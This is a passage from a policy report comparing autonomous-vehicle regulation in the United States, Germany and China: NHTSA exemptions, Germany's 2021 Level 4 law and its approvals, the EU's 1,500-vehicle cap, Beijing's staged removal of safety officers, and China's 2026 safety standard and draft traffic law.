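NHTSA plans to make exemptions like this one unnecessary. It is revising the standards it waived for Zoox, along with those for gear shifting, tire placards, controls and displays, and electronic stability control. Once it finishes, a car without pedals or mirrors could comply with the standards, and its maker could certify it without seeking approval.

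This makes sense for the standards themselves, since a brake standard should be about stopping. But the operational authorizations depend on the exemption. A future robotaxi that complies with the revised standards won't need one, so NHTSA will have no grant through which to impose monthly reports, weather limits or a power to halt the fleet. The first federal stages would then apply to a shrinking group of older vehicles.

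Tesla may not wait for the revisions. It has not applied for an exemption for the Cybercab, its two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. A former Cruise executive told Axios that NHTSA's position on driving performance would make it easier for Tesla to self-certify. Zoox's experience since 2022 suggests that NHTSA may still challenge such a certification, and that the challenge could take years.

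A federal standard for how automated vehicles drive would fill the gap. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for one, and it intends to use Zoox's reports for the same purpose. Such a standard is difficult to write because the law requires it to be objective. Two laboratories can measure a stopping distance and get the same answer, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test for how a car should behave when a police officer waves it through a red light. The partnership runs until about 2029, and NHTSA could finish rewriting the equipment standards well before then, which would leave a period with neither exemptions nor driving standards.

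Congress could close it sooner but probably won't. On July 22, 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked lawmakers to lift the caps on deployment and create a voluntary pilot program that would override state laws. He also asked for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. Congress could lift the caps by changing little more than a number in the statute, but a working data-sharing system would take years to build, so the order in which Congress acted would matter.

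The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill that a House committee has advanced, would require makers of driverless commercial trucks and buses to produce a safety case documenting that the vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver, a comparison Part 555 lacks. Representative Kevin Mullin of California has introduced a narrower bill on emergencies. It would require companies to answer a hotline within 30 seconds and comply within two minutes with orders to keep their cars out of an area, much as California's 2026 rules do. It would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how the cars support emergency crews.

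Baker Donelson describes the congressional efforts as stalled for now. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

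## Germany's Level 4 law of 2021

Germany wrote requirements for how a driverless car should drive into law in 2021, before any company was ready to run a regular Level 4 service there. The United States still has no federal standard of this kind. The German law has allowed driverless services ever since. However, *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the research service of the German parliament, reports that the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) said in April 2026 that no vehicle in the country had a Level 4 operating permit.

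### From Level 3 to remote driving

Germany began with Level 3 in 2017, when an amendment to the Road Traffic Act let drivers turn their attention away from the road while the system drives. They must take over immediately when the system signals them to do so, or when they should notice that conditions no longer suit it. The car must record when the system was on and when it signaled the driver to take over, so that after a crash a court can determine whether the driver responded too late or the system failed.

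The transport ministry started work on Level 4 rules in 2019, and the resulting act took effect in July 2021. An ordinance, the AFGBV, followed a year later with the detailed approval rules. The ministry wanted one national procedure to replace exemptions from the federal states. It also wanted to allow as many uses as possible, so the act restricts where a vehicle may drive itself but does not limit its uses to a fixed list.

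The 2021 law did not cover remote driving. The government added it in a separate ordinance in 2025, under which a person who steers remotely counts as the driver, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Before then, companies needed an individual exemption for each remote driving operation.

Neither the European Union nor the United Nations had rules for using these vehicles when Germany passed its two acts. The KBA has told parliament that Germany took a pioneering role, which is true of its legislation.

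### The approvals

A company needs three approvals to run a Level 4 vehicle and a fourth to sell rides in it (Kizilirmak, *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, 2026).

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating permit | KBA | The vehicle and its driving system, for the kind of area it is meant for |
| Operating area | State authority, or Autobahn GmbH on its motorways | The particular streets or route |
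| Registration | Ordinary registration authority | Number plates, once the company shows the first two approvals and insurance |
| Passenger licence | Passenger transport authority | Paid or commercial rides |

To get an operating permit, a vehicle must be able to do the whole driving task in its operating area without constant supervision. It must also obey traffic law, which is difficult because human drivers routinely bend the rules. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street and the only way past is across a solid line, the car must stop in a safe state, send data about the scene to its technical supervisor and propose a maneuver. If the supervisor approves, the car must still check the maneuver and refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

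The act defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. That is stricter than SAE's definition, though the safest possible place may still be a traffic lane. The car must also stop when it reaches the edge of its operating area, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio link to the supervisor. Stopping after a lost link is sensible for a single car, but Germany has never had a fleet big enough to show what happens when hundreds of cars lose their links at once.

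If harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life first and may not weigh one person against another by personal characteristics. This clause addresses the famous puzzle about whom a car should hit, but the problems in San Francisco mostly involved fire hoses, traffic cones and buses.

In June 2026 the German government told parliament that a vehicle must show the required safety "in every single test case" (*Forschungs-, Technologie- und Transferstand beim autonomen Fahren in Deutschland*, 2026). This prevents a company from hiding a weakness behind a good average, but the rule's effectiveness depends entirely on which cases are tested. Car suppliers found the approval process too complicated and wanted uniform scenarios, tests and assessment methods, according to a question put to the Bundestag in 2023.

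Approval of the operating area is less settled. The act doesn't specify what an area should look like, and the ministry's 2024 assessment guide is only a recommendation to the states. Companies fear that the sixteen states will develop different procedures. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, wants a single rule for all of them, according to its *Unterstützung autonome Fahrzeuge in Deutschland zuzulassen ("Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren")* (2025).

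The authorities have had to practice on fictitious applications. The KBA, the state of Baden-Württemberg and several industry associations simulated an area approval, but left out the road test because they had no vehicle. Inspectors later planned to include one, using a Munich university's research car and a fictitious application for Berlin. The car completed its test drive there in 2026, according to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr*, which reported that the technology could be in use from 2028. These exercises were a good way to find gaps in the procedure before a real company depended on it, but the test drive took place about five years after the act.

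Bitkom, the digital industry's association, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the vehicle and area approvals duplicate some checks. It wants the states to accept proofs that the KBA has already checked. That is reasonable where the requirements are identical. The local review is still useful, because a state official may know about a tram crossing or a flood-prone underpass that the KBA is unaware of.

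### Keeper, supervisor and maker

German law puts most of the daily duties on the vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would usually be the operating company. The keeper must maintain the vehicle, check it every day before it sets off, and either provide its technical supervision or assign that to someone else.

The technical supervisor must be a human. Germany created the role partly to satisfy the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty written with human drivers in mind. Both the supervisor and passengers can deactivate the vehicle.

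When asked in June 2026, the German government said it had no plans to let public authorities stop, redirect or take over automated vehicles for public safety or law enforcement. Police who need a street cleared would therefore have to work through the company. The government reasonably worries about outsiders taking control of cars, and any official override would need strong protection against hackers. But police could be allowed to order the supervisor to clear the street within a set time without getting remote control of the vehicles. The government could settle such a procedure now, while there are few vehicles to clear.

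The keeper is liable for damage even if it did nothing wrong, and a software fault normally doesn't remove that liability. For automated driving, the law doubles the usual maximum liability for personal injury to 10 million euros. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. An injured pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer and doesn't have to prove what failed in the software.

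The insurer may then try to recover the money from the maker, which is liable for product defects. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, such claims often fail because insurers can't get enough system data to prove a specific fault. The act requires Level 4 vehicles to collect data for accident investigations, but data protection law makes that data harder to access. The victim is paid quickly, which is the main purpose of liability law, but the claim can be settled without anyone finding out why the crash happened.

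Several companies find the staffing and monitoring duties excessive. Some object to the qualifications required for supervisors and for the workers who do the daily checks. The car supplier Continental wants the monitoring duties simplified because it considers broad testing and series operation unrealistic without that change. The companies may be right about the daily checks, since inspecting every car before every shift could be expensive for a large fleet. The case for relaxing supervision is weaker while nobody in Germany has operated a large driverless fleet.

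### Europe's limit of 1,500 vehicles

Germany intended its act as a stopgap until common European rules existed. Those rules, EU Regulation 2022/1426, arrived in August 2022, a month after the AFGBV took effect. They set technical requirements and tests for fully automated driving systems, so a manufacturer can get European type approval for a vehicle instead of a German operating permit.

The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a fixed area, vehicles that run between fixed hubs, and automated parking. The maker must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its intended area throughout its life. The regulation doesn't give a company the right to operate wherever it likes, and Germany requires separate approval of the operating area.

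A maker can use this route only for a small series of at most 1,500 vehicles a year in the EU. In July 2022 the European Commission explained that companies had tested only a few prototypes worldwide, and that a small series would let regulators gain experience with the first commercial vehicles. It planned to develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The limit was still in place in late May 2026, though the Commission had announced plans to allow unlimited series.

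The reasoning behind the cap was good, because it made permission to expand depend on what regulators learned from a modest fleet, but Germany never got such a fleet. Bitkom and Continental both want larger series, since a maker will hesitate to spend heavily on a vehicle it can sell only in small numbers. Without that fleet, the Commission has to decide on larger series with much less European road experience than it expected.

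### What companies do with test permits

Companies that are not ready for an operating permit can ask the KBA for a test permit. The application includes the company's development plan. By June 2024, the KBA had approved 91 systems and was considering another 31 applications. By April 2026, it had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or Level 4. We can't tell from these numbers how fast testing grew, because the 2024 count is of systems and the 2026 count is of vehicles.

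Most permit holders are large manufacturers or startups. Local transport companies usually run the other projects, about 15 public transport trials with buses and shuttles. One project, in Friedrichshafen and Mannheim, ended in early 2026 after 58 months. No Level 4 pilot had become a regular service by then. Another shuttle received a test permit as late as November 2026, according to idw's *Erprobungsgenehmigung für automatisiertes Shuttle auf öffentlicher Straße* (2026).

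The test permits can be very broad. In August 2026 Momenta became the first Chinese company with a nationwide permit for Level 4 testing (Huang, 2026, *China's Momenta wins nationwide Level 4 testing permit in Germany*). It may test in cities throughout the country without being limited to particular routes (*Momenta Receives Nationwide L4 Testing Approval from the German KBA*). Waymo announced in September that it would begin tests in Munich and hoped to offer a commercial service there around the end of 2027. So the KBA is not keeping foreign companies or new technology off German roads.

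A truck with no cab has gone further than the other vehicles in operating without a human on board. The Swedish company Einride and the supermarket chain Lidl began using it in September 2026 to supply a store in Hesse. Einride described the KBA's permission as the first of its kind. The truck covers about 400 meters of road at night, at no more than 25 kilometers an hour, with a second vehicle accompanying it (Kellerhoff 2026, *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw*). It is unclear whether the KBA issued an operating permit or a test permit. If it was an operating permit, Germany passed a legal milestone, but the truck's exposure to public traffic is very small.

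No company is known to have received an operating permit for regular passenger service by early December 2026.

### Volkswagen's minibuses in Hamburg

Volkswagen has come as close as anyone to a German robotaxi service. Its subsidiary MOIA runs a shared-ride service in Hamburg and is testing the ID. Buzz AD, an electric minibus with an automated driving system. Volkswagen aimed to operate the minibus commercially without a driver in Germany in 2026, and Mercedes had a similar plan for an S-Class robotaxi.

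The Hamburg trial is part of the ALIKE project, which began in October 2023 with a budget of 52 million euros, half of it from the federal government. On July 15, 2026, MOIA opened rides to selected residents who had registered in advance (trend.at, *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen*, 2026). The rides were free, and a safety operator sat in each vehicle (Popa, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, 2026). MOIA also planned to launch in the United States later that year.

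By December 3, more than 1,000 people could book a ride, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. MOIA and Hochbahn, the city's transport company, each had ten vehicles in the project, all still with safety drivers. Hochbahn planned to carry its own employees from January 2027 and selected passengers after that. The project was due to end in October 2026, but the partners extended it to the end of June 2027.

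The order of exposure is careful, and twenty minibuses are few enough that safety drivers can catch most mistakes. But as in Waymo's freeway tests, safety drivers may hide the system's mistakes by stepping in early. MOIA can record each intervention and simulate the rest of the maneuver, but a simulation won't fully show how a passenger reacts to an empty driver's seat, or how long a stuck minibus blocks a street when nobody on board can move it.

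The law alone does not explain the missed target. Series production of the ID. Buzz AD won't begin until 2027, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen*, so even a quick approval in 2026 could not have put many of them on the road that year.

### Mercedes gets its approval and drops the product

Mercedes won approval for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system and the first approved under UN Regulation 157, an international standard for cars that keep themselves in a lane. The first version worked at up to 60 kilometers an hour, so it was mainly useful in traffic jams. Since 2025 it has been allowed to reach 95 if the car is following another vehicle in the right-hand lane of a motorway. BMW received Germany's second approval, for a similar system limited to 60.

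Drive Pilot had some advantages over a robotaxi in the approval process. It did a narrow job in simple traffic with a licensed driver in the seat, and the KBA could test it against a standard that other countries also accepted. Mercedes could therefore hope to sell it abroad. An approval valid only in Germany is less useful to a company that sells cars worldwide.

The approvals did not create much of a market. The option cost about 6,000 euros, and buyers could use it only on certain roads at certain speeds. In January 2026 Mercedes said the new S-Class would not have Level 3 for the time being, and BMW soon announced that it would drop its system too. Press reports cited high costs and weak demand. Mercedes turned to a more capable form of Level 2, which works on many more roads but requires the driver to watch the road.

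Nobody outside the companies knows how many cars had the Level 3 systems. The KBA counts registered S-Class and 7 Series cars, but its figures don't show which ones have the option, and the Federal Statistical Office has no numbers either. Germany examined the systems closely before sale but then couldn't tell how widely the public was exposed to them. A short reporting duty would have solved this, since the makers know which cars they equipped.

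### Was the gate too high?

Kizilirmak sees the lack of regular service as the expected result of deliberately putting testing and proof of safety ahead of rapid growth. This approach has protected the public from some risks. Most of the vehicles have safety drivers, so there has been little chance of a crash in Germany like Cruise's in San Francisco.

It is too early to tell how well the KBA's approval process works, because few manufacturers have gone through it. Requiring a car to detect its own limits helps only if the KBA's tests find the right faults, and no German passenger fleet has yet shown whether they do. *Die Zukunft fährt autonom*, the federal government's 2024 strategy, still described regular operation throughout Germany as a future development.

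On the opposite reading, the law demanded too much too soon. MOIA complains that Europe concentrates on regulation while the United States and China benefit from a leaner approach, but this complaint is too general to show which rule should go. The association of German transport companies (VDV), whose members would run many of the vehicles, said in 2025 that the law already made regular driverless service possible in principle and needed changes only in its details. The research institute Fraunhofer IAO similarly found in 2024 that the basic framework was adequate but the procedures were troublesome. The studies drew heavily on information from companies, so their agreement with industry is weaker evidence than it looks.

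The VDV's most concrete complaint is about software updates. It wants companies to be able to improve passenger comfort without a new assessment of the whole system, as long as the update doesn't affect safety. Regulators should accept this for a change to the booking screen, but be more careful with an update that makes braking smoother, which a company might also call a comfort feature. Waymo's repeated trouble with construction zones is a good reason to examine safety updates before the cars return to the same roads.

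At present a company gathers most of its evidence with a safety driver and then has to qualify for full driverless operation. This is probably the worst flaw in the sequence, and Bitkom has identified it. Bitkom wants the test permit to expressly allow driverless testing, introduced in two steps, because some things can be learned only when no responsible person is in the vehicle. A small driverless test fleet, in a limited area and without public passengers, would give the KBA better evidence to judge. It would also expose other road users to some risk before the final approval, so the permit would need to cap the number of vehicles and require prompt reports of every stop and near miss.

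This change would let a company that is nearly ready produce the evidence the KBA needs, and let the KBA practice on ten empty vehicles before it has to decide about a thousand. It would not enlarge the small European market or create demand for a 6,000-euro traffic-jam feature.

No official evaluation of the 2021 act appears to have been published by December 2026. When members of parliament asked in June 2026 which regulatory changes were needed, the government replied that it would develop the legal framework further to allow innovation while keeping safety high. The KBA publishes a list of test permits, but other companies, and the states that will have to approve operating areas, can't learn from it what went wrong during the tests.

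## China's pilot zones and national access pilots

Chinese cities let companies run driverless taxis years before any national law mentioned them, whereas Germany passed a national law first. Three Chinese ministries wrote rules for road tests in 2018. Cities then let companies carry passengers, charge fares and leave the driver's seat empty. Since 2023, the ministries have also run a separate pilot for vehicle models that manufacturers want to sell. As a result, China has far more experience with driverless fleets than Germany, but outsiders can find out very little about what went wrong.

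### National test rules, local versions

In April 2018 China's ministries for industry, public security and transport issued the first national rules for testing automated cars on public roads. A test driver had to stay in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the car could not carry anyone unconnected with the test. Within about three years nearly 30 provincial-level governments had issued their own test rules, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service.

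A revised version took effect in September 2021 and added "demonstration application", in which a car carries people or goods on a trial basis. To qualify, a car had to drive at least 1,000 kilometers or 240 hours in autonomous mode on the roads it would use, without a traffic violation or an at-fault crash.

That is about 620 miles, while California now requires 50,000 in each phase. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because California counts the miles from a company's whole test program. The Chinese condition also has the advantage that the distance must be driven on the roads where passengers will ride. But a mediocre human driver can easily cover 1,000 kilometers without causing a crash, and a car that kept stopping in front of buses might pass too.

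Cities divided the stages further. The Shanghai government's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), in force since February 2022, provides for road testing, demonstration application, demonstration operation (generally a trial commercial service) and full commercial operation. In nearby Wuxi, companies can go through the stages with or without a driver, but must advance level by level under *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*.

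Cities also set entry conditions for companies. Shantou, on the southern coast, requires them to monitor every car remotely, be able to reconstruct incidents, and have insurance or a guarantee of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car, according to 汕头市人民政府's *道路测试与示范主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*.

### How Beijing moved the safety officer out of the car

Beijing began its demonstration zone in September 2020, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Passes Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2025). *北京市智能网联汽车政策先行区总体实施方案*, a plan from the city's economy and information technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局), set out an area with special rules that covered 225 square kilometers of Yizhuang New Town, Daxing airport and about 143 kilometers of fast roads. The city government could later extend the area to other districts.

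Beijing already had a procedure for judging applications, set out in 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*. Three city departments ran it jointly, a panel of experts assessed each company, and an outside body monitored the tests and collected data. Baidu, best known for its search engine, and Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, were the first companies to go through the later stages.

| Date | Safety officer | What the city allowed |
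|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | Driver's seat | Paid rides, with up to 100 cars |
| Apr 2022 | Passenger seat | Free public rides |
| July 2022 | Passenger seat | Paid rides, with 30 cars at first |
| Nov 2022 | Back seat | Tests |
| Dec 2022 | Outside the car | Tests |
| Mar 2023 | Outside the car | Free public rides |
| July 2023 | Outside the car | Paid rides |

Beijing let companies charge fares while a safety officer sat at the wheel. When it moved the officer further away, it usually made the companies start again with tests or free rides. This was a sensible use of stages, because fares give companies a reason to add cars, and the city held that incentive back when the safety arrangement changed.

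Bitkom wants Germany to add the stage of testing with an empty car. A safety officer in the passenger seat may be able to stop the car but can't easily correct its steering, so the system's mistakes are easier to notice than with a driver at the wheel. 交汇点新闻's *作答｜探访打造智能车辆“最强大脑”的年轻人* (2026), a newspaper feature on Pony.ai, dates the company's first test without a safety officer to the end of 2022. A Pony.ai manager described having no safety officer as the difference between zero and one.

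The back-seat stage probably didn't teach much. It lasted little more than a month for the leading companies, and someone in the back seat can do little more than a remote worker, apart from dealing with passengers or the police. The seven months between the first empty-car tests and paid service were more useful.

### Beijing's regulation of 2025

Beijing's legislature turned this practice into law with a regulation that passed in December 2024 and took effect in April 2025 (full text in 北京市人民代表大会常务委员会, 2024). The regulation lets companies move from testing to ordinary taxi service in four steps.

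1. The economy bureau approves road tests and picks the roads, and the police issue temporary plates.
2. A company that has completed its tests and met the required conditions can apply to carry people or goods in a demonstration.
3. After the demonstration, it can apply for a safety assessment, by an expert panel or an approved laboratory. Cars that pass can get automated-vehicle plates.
4. The transport department then decides whether the company may run a "road application pilot", such as a taxi or freight service.

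The regulation contains no mileage target, incident limit or fixed fleet size. City departments write the conditions for each step in separate rules, and the transport department sets the total number of vehicles for each use based on road capacity. This makes conditions easy to tighten after an incident, but also easy to loosen without public debate.

Under the regulation, a pilot program must have safety officers and staff who monitor the cars from a control platform. Both must be ready to take control of the cars, so they have more responsibility than remote assistants in California.

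The fines are small. A company that runs a pilot without permission is fined 30,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $4,000 to $14,000, and forfeits what it earned. If it neglects maintenance and refuses to correct the problem, the fine is at most 30,000 yuan. If the neglect has serious consequences, the transport department can end the pilot. That would hurt a robotaxi company far more than a fine, as the loss of its permits hurt Cruise.

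The division of duties is a more serious weakness. The economy bureau promotes the industry, approves its tests and organizes its safety assessments, so the department with the most reason to want a large robotaxi industry is also the first to judge whether a car is safe. The bureau doesn't act alone, since the police handle crashes and the transport department admits companies to pilots.

### Shenzhen and Wuhan

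Shenzhen's 2022 regulation concentrated on who is responsible for violations and crashes. If the car has a driver, the driver is responsible for violations and for crashes that are the car's fault. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager is responsible, and can try to recover the money from the maker if a defect caused the crash. Beijing's later regulation leaves the police to handle violations and crashes "under the relevant national provisions", which in 2025 barely covered cars with no driver.

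Shenzhen's transport bureau (深圳市交通运输局) also planned to open more complex roads gradually and let districts recognize each other's test results, according to its draft revision of the city's test rules, *深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（修订征求意见稿）*. A company could then expand to other districts without repeating the same tests.

Wuhan expanded much faster. In August 2022 it let Baidu sell rides with no staff in the car, eleven months before Beijing did. The service began in a 13-square-kilometer area and ran only in the daytime. Within two years it covered more than 3,000 square kilometers, over ten times the size of Yizhuang New Town. A good record in the small area would have been weak evidence about the large one, because the fleet grew along with the area. In 2026 many of Wuhan's robotaxis stopped at the same time, and the authorities froze new permits that year.

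### The pilot for production models

City permits mostly cover a company's own fleet, but a manufacturer needs the industry ministry's approval to sell automated cars across the country. On November 17, 2023, four ministries opened a pilot for Level 3 and Level 4 models that were ready for mass production.

Each manufacturer must apply in a consortium with the organization that will use the cars, such as a taxi operator. The provincial authorities review the plan before the central government considers it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Pilot Program for Intelligent Connected Vehicles including licensing requirements*. If the industry ministry admits the model, the consortium may run it on certain roads in one city. *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023), a law firm's commentary, notes that a safety officer must sit in the driver's seat throughout.

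This applies to Level 4 cars too, so the national pilot started out stricter than Beijing, which had allowed paid rides in cars with no staff on board four months earlier. The ministries had reason to be stricter with models that manufacturers might later sell to thousands of private owners.

The implementation guide from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (工业和信息化部), *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, has parts on vehicle models, users, road use, and suspension and exit. It requires manufacturers to employ dedicated teams for component failures, hazards in normal operation, cybersecurity and software updates. California's safety case covers much the same subjects, but in China the ministry reviews them before sale.

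In June 2024 the ministries chose nine consortia for the pilot, which included BYD, Changan, NIO and makers of buses and trucks. Cities prepared roads for it. Chongqing designated 10 city streets totaling 36.57 kilometers and 7 expressways totaling 88.94 kilometers, according to 重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *关于指定开放智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点路段的通告* (2024).

The industry ministry did not admit any car for another eighteen months. In December 2025 it conditionally approved two Level 3 models. Changan's Deepal sedan may drive itself in congested traffic in Chongqing at up to 50 kilometers an hour, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S may do the same in Beijing at up to 80. The Arcfox began pilot operation in January 2026 on expressways including the one to Daxing airport, according to IT之家's *北京2026上半年乘用车L2级辅助驾驶渗透率达77.5%，高于全国70.5%的平均水平* (2026).

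In 2020, 11 government bodies published a strategy that called for large-scale production of Level 3 cars by 2025. China had approved two models by then. Both were limited to a few roads and did less than the Mercedes system already available to German buyers. On Level 3 cars, the ministries were about as cautious as the KBA.

### Remote staff

The transport ministry's December 2023 service guidelines cover automated vehicles that carry passengers or freight for money. Conditionally and highly automated taxis (Levels 3 and 4) must have a driver or safety officer on board. Taxis classed as fully automated may instead use remote safety officers in a designated area if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three taxis.

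The ratio roughly limits how many cars a company can assign to each officer, which California's rules don't do. But if forty cars get lost in the same storm, thirteen or fourteen officers will have to decide which to help first.

Local governments can give force to the guidelines, which are not themselves a law. Nanxun, a district of Huzhou in eastern China, lists them alongside the national traffic law as a basis for its own rules (湖州市人民政府, *南浔区智能网联车辆道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则（试行）*, 2025).

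### The 2026 standard and the draft traffic law

In August 2026 the industry ministry announced China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2027 and covers Level 3 and Level 4 cars, buses and trucks, but not automated parking, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Driver assistance systems also got a mandatory standard that summer, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car.

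The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, and must not pose an unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users. 北京青年报's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), a newspaper report based on the ministry's announcement, describes three kinds of checks. Inspectors examine the company's safety management, then its safety file for the product, which resembles a safety case. An outside laboratory then uses standard scenarios to test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads.

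This fills the gap that NHTSA acknowledged in the American rules when it exempted Zoox. The human benchmark is also a good choice. Judging by Exponent's findings, the Cruise car that dragged a woman in 2023 would have failed it. Laboratory tests would reveal such a fault only if somebody had included a person under the car among the scenarios.

The traffic law is less far along. On August 25, 2026, the national legislature's standing committee held a first reading of a full revision with a chapter on automated vehicles. The public then had 30 days to comment, according to 紫牛新闻's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). No second reading had been reported by early December.

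Under the draft, a car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before it could be registered and driven. If it broke a rule while driving itself, the police would penalize the manufacturer or importer. If that company claimed the automated system was not involved, it would have to prove it. 吴 (2026), in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*, adds that police could obtain the vehicle's data after a crash. The manufacturer would also have to prevent the system from switching on outside its operational design domain.

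Shenzhen, by contrast, holds the owner or manager responsible. The national version has the advantage of penalizing a company that can usually fix the fault. But car companies build the vehicles that Pony.ai fits with its driving system, so the rules will need to specify which company counts as the manufacturer. The Ministry of Public Security is to lead the drafting of those details, according to 法治日报's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026).

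In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised on the chapter, said the draft doesn't settle who is liable while control passes between the car and a person. He also warned that a carmaker might switch the system off or tamper with it to avoid blame. The American crash-reporting order partly avoids this problem with its 30-second window. A similar rule in China would make a last-second handover much less useful as a defense.

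| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| National test rules, 2018 | Replaced in 2021 |
| National test rules, 2021 | In force on a trial basis, through local rules |
| Shenzhen's 2022 and Beijing's 2025 regulations | Binding in each city |
| Four-ministry notice, 2023 | In force for companies in the pilot |
| Transport ministry's guidelines, 2023 | Guidance, which local rules may adopt |
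| GB 44721-2026 | Adopted; binding from July 1, 2027 |
| Revised traffic law | Draft |

### Why start with cities?

Local trials confine the first cars to a known area, under officials who know its roads, and let cities try different rules. Yu, Zhu and Zheng (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing*, argue that a national law was still premature and that local legislation could build up experience for one. The ministries also planned to use evidence from the pilot to write laws and standards, according to an early draft of the 2023 notice (工业和信息化部, *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知（征求意见稿）*).

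This worked reasonably well for questions that differ from one city to another. National legislators could study Shenzhen's liability rules before writing their own, and Beijing showed that a city could remove the safety officer from the car in small steps. Legislators writing a single national law in 2018 would have had to guess how to handle both issues.

Pilot zones work less well for containing harm. A traffic jam in Wuhan affects only Wuhan, but a software fault there could also affect other cities, because a company is likely to run much the same system everywhere. By 2025 Pony.ai was selling driverless rides in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai. If one city found that the company's cars misread flooded streets, the others would need to know that day.

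Cities also want the industry. Guangzhou's industry bureau said in a notice that it aimed to build a smart-car city with output worth a trillion yuan (广州市工业和信息化局, 2023). Its list of demonstration projects included an automated ride-hailing service that had to average at least 40 kilometers between human takeovers. At that minimum, a taxi that drives 200 kilometers a day would need five takeovers. The list wasn't a driverless permit, and that rate may be acceptable with an alert driver at the wheel, but it is a very low standard for a technology the city hoped to spread.

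The opening article of Chongqing's rules names both faster commercialization and risk control as aims (重庆市经济和信息化委员会's *重庆市智能网联汽车道路测试与应用实施细则（试行）* (2022)). Both are legitimate, but a city that slows down may lose a company's offices and factories to a neighbor. It bears that loss alone, even though every city benefits from the faults it finds.

Mutual recognition may add to the pressure. Beijing can simplify its approval for a company that has already tested elsewhere, which avoids needless repeat tests. But if a lenient city approves a car on weak evidence, that evidence can then help the car get approved in a stricter city. Beijing's officials may look at the conditions and results of the outside tests, so they can prevent this by asking for incident records as well as mileage.

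### What outsiders can see

The industry ministry publishes national totals for testing, and 中国电子报, a trade newspaper, reported those for the end of 2023.

| Cumulative total | End of 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test and demonstration licenses | More than 5,200 | More than 20,000 |
| Open test roads | More than 22,000 km | More than 57,000 km |
| Distance tested | 88 million km | More than 220 million km |

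These figures don't include crashes, so researchers can't use them to calculate a crash rate. The figures also combine all companies, and cars with and without a safety officer. It is unclear which driving the total distance includes. Pony.ai alone reports more than 100 million kilometers on public roads, almost half the national total, but its figure may include driving abroad or paid trips that the ministry doesn't count.

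Beijing's figures also leave out the number of crashes and stuck cars. *北京市上半年乘用车新车L2级组合辅助驾驶渗透率达77.5%* (陈, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a deputy head of the economy bureau announced more than 1,500 test licenses and 65 million kilometers.

The authorities know much more. Under the 2021 national rules, companies must report any crash that kills or seriously injures someone to the city and provincial authorities within 24 hours. In Beijing, companies upload operating data to a city platform, report crashes to the police and supply an analysis when officials ask for one. Shanghai plans to monitor tests through a city data platform, according to a draft revision of its rules, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）（征求意见稿）*.

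Beijing's regulation requires a public annual report on automated driving. It must cover how the city has carried out its policies, whether the open roads suit the technology, and the effects on traffic, travel and industry. The required topics don't include crashes, though officials may add other matters. Shanghai's working group, 上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组, also publishes a yearly report, and its *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2023年度）* (2024) includes a section on safety management.

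Beijing's regulation requires companies to let a vehicle's owners and managers look up its operating data, and to let users see data on crashes and faults that happened while they were using it. It gives no such right to pedestrians hit by the vehicle or to researchers who want to compare companies. In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA publishes crash reports that name the company.

Other Chinese cities need this information most. An official in a city that is about to admit its first driverless taxis can't tell from the published totals whether Beijing's cars blocked fire engines last winter. The industry ministry plans a further standard for exchanging data on safety events, which could give regulators a common definition of an incident. In the meantime, Beijing could add crashes, stranded cars and kilometers driven without a safety officer to its annual report, since companies already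 send the city much of the data it would need.

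## Fleets that stopped all at once: San Francisco in 2025 and Wuhan in 2026

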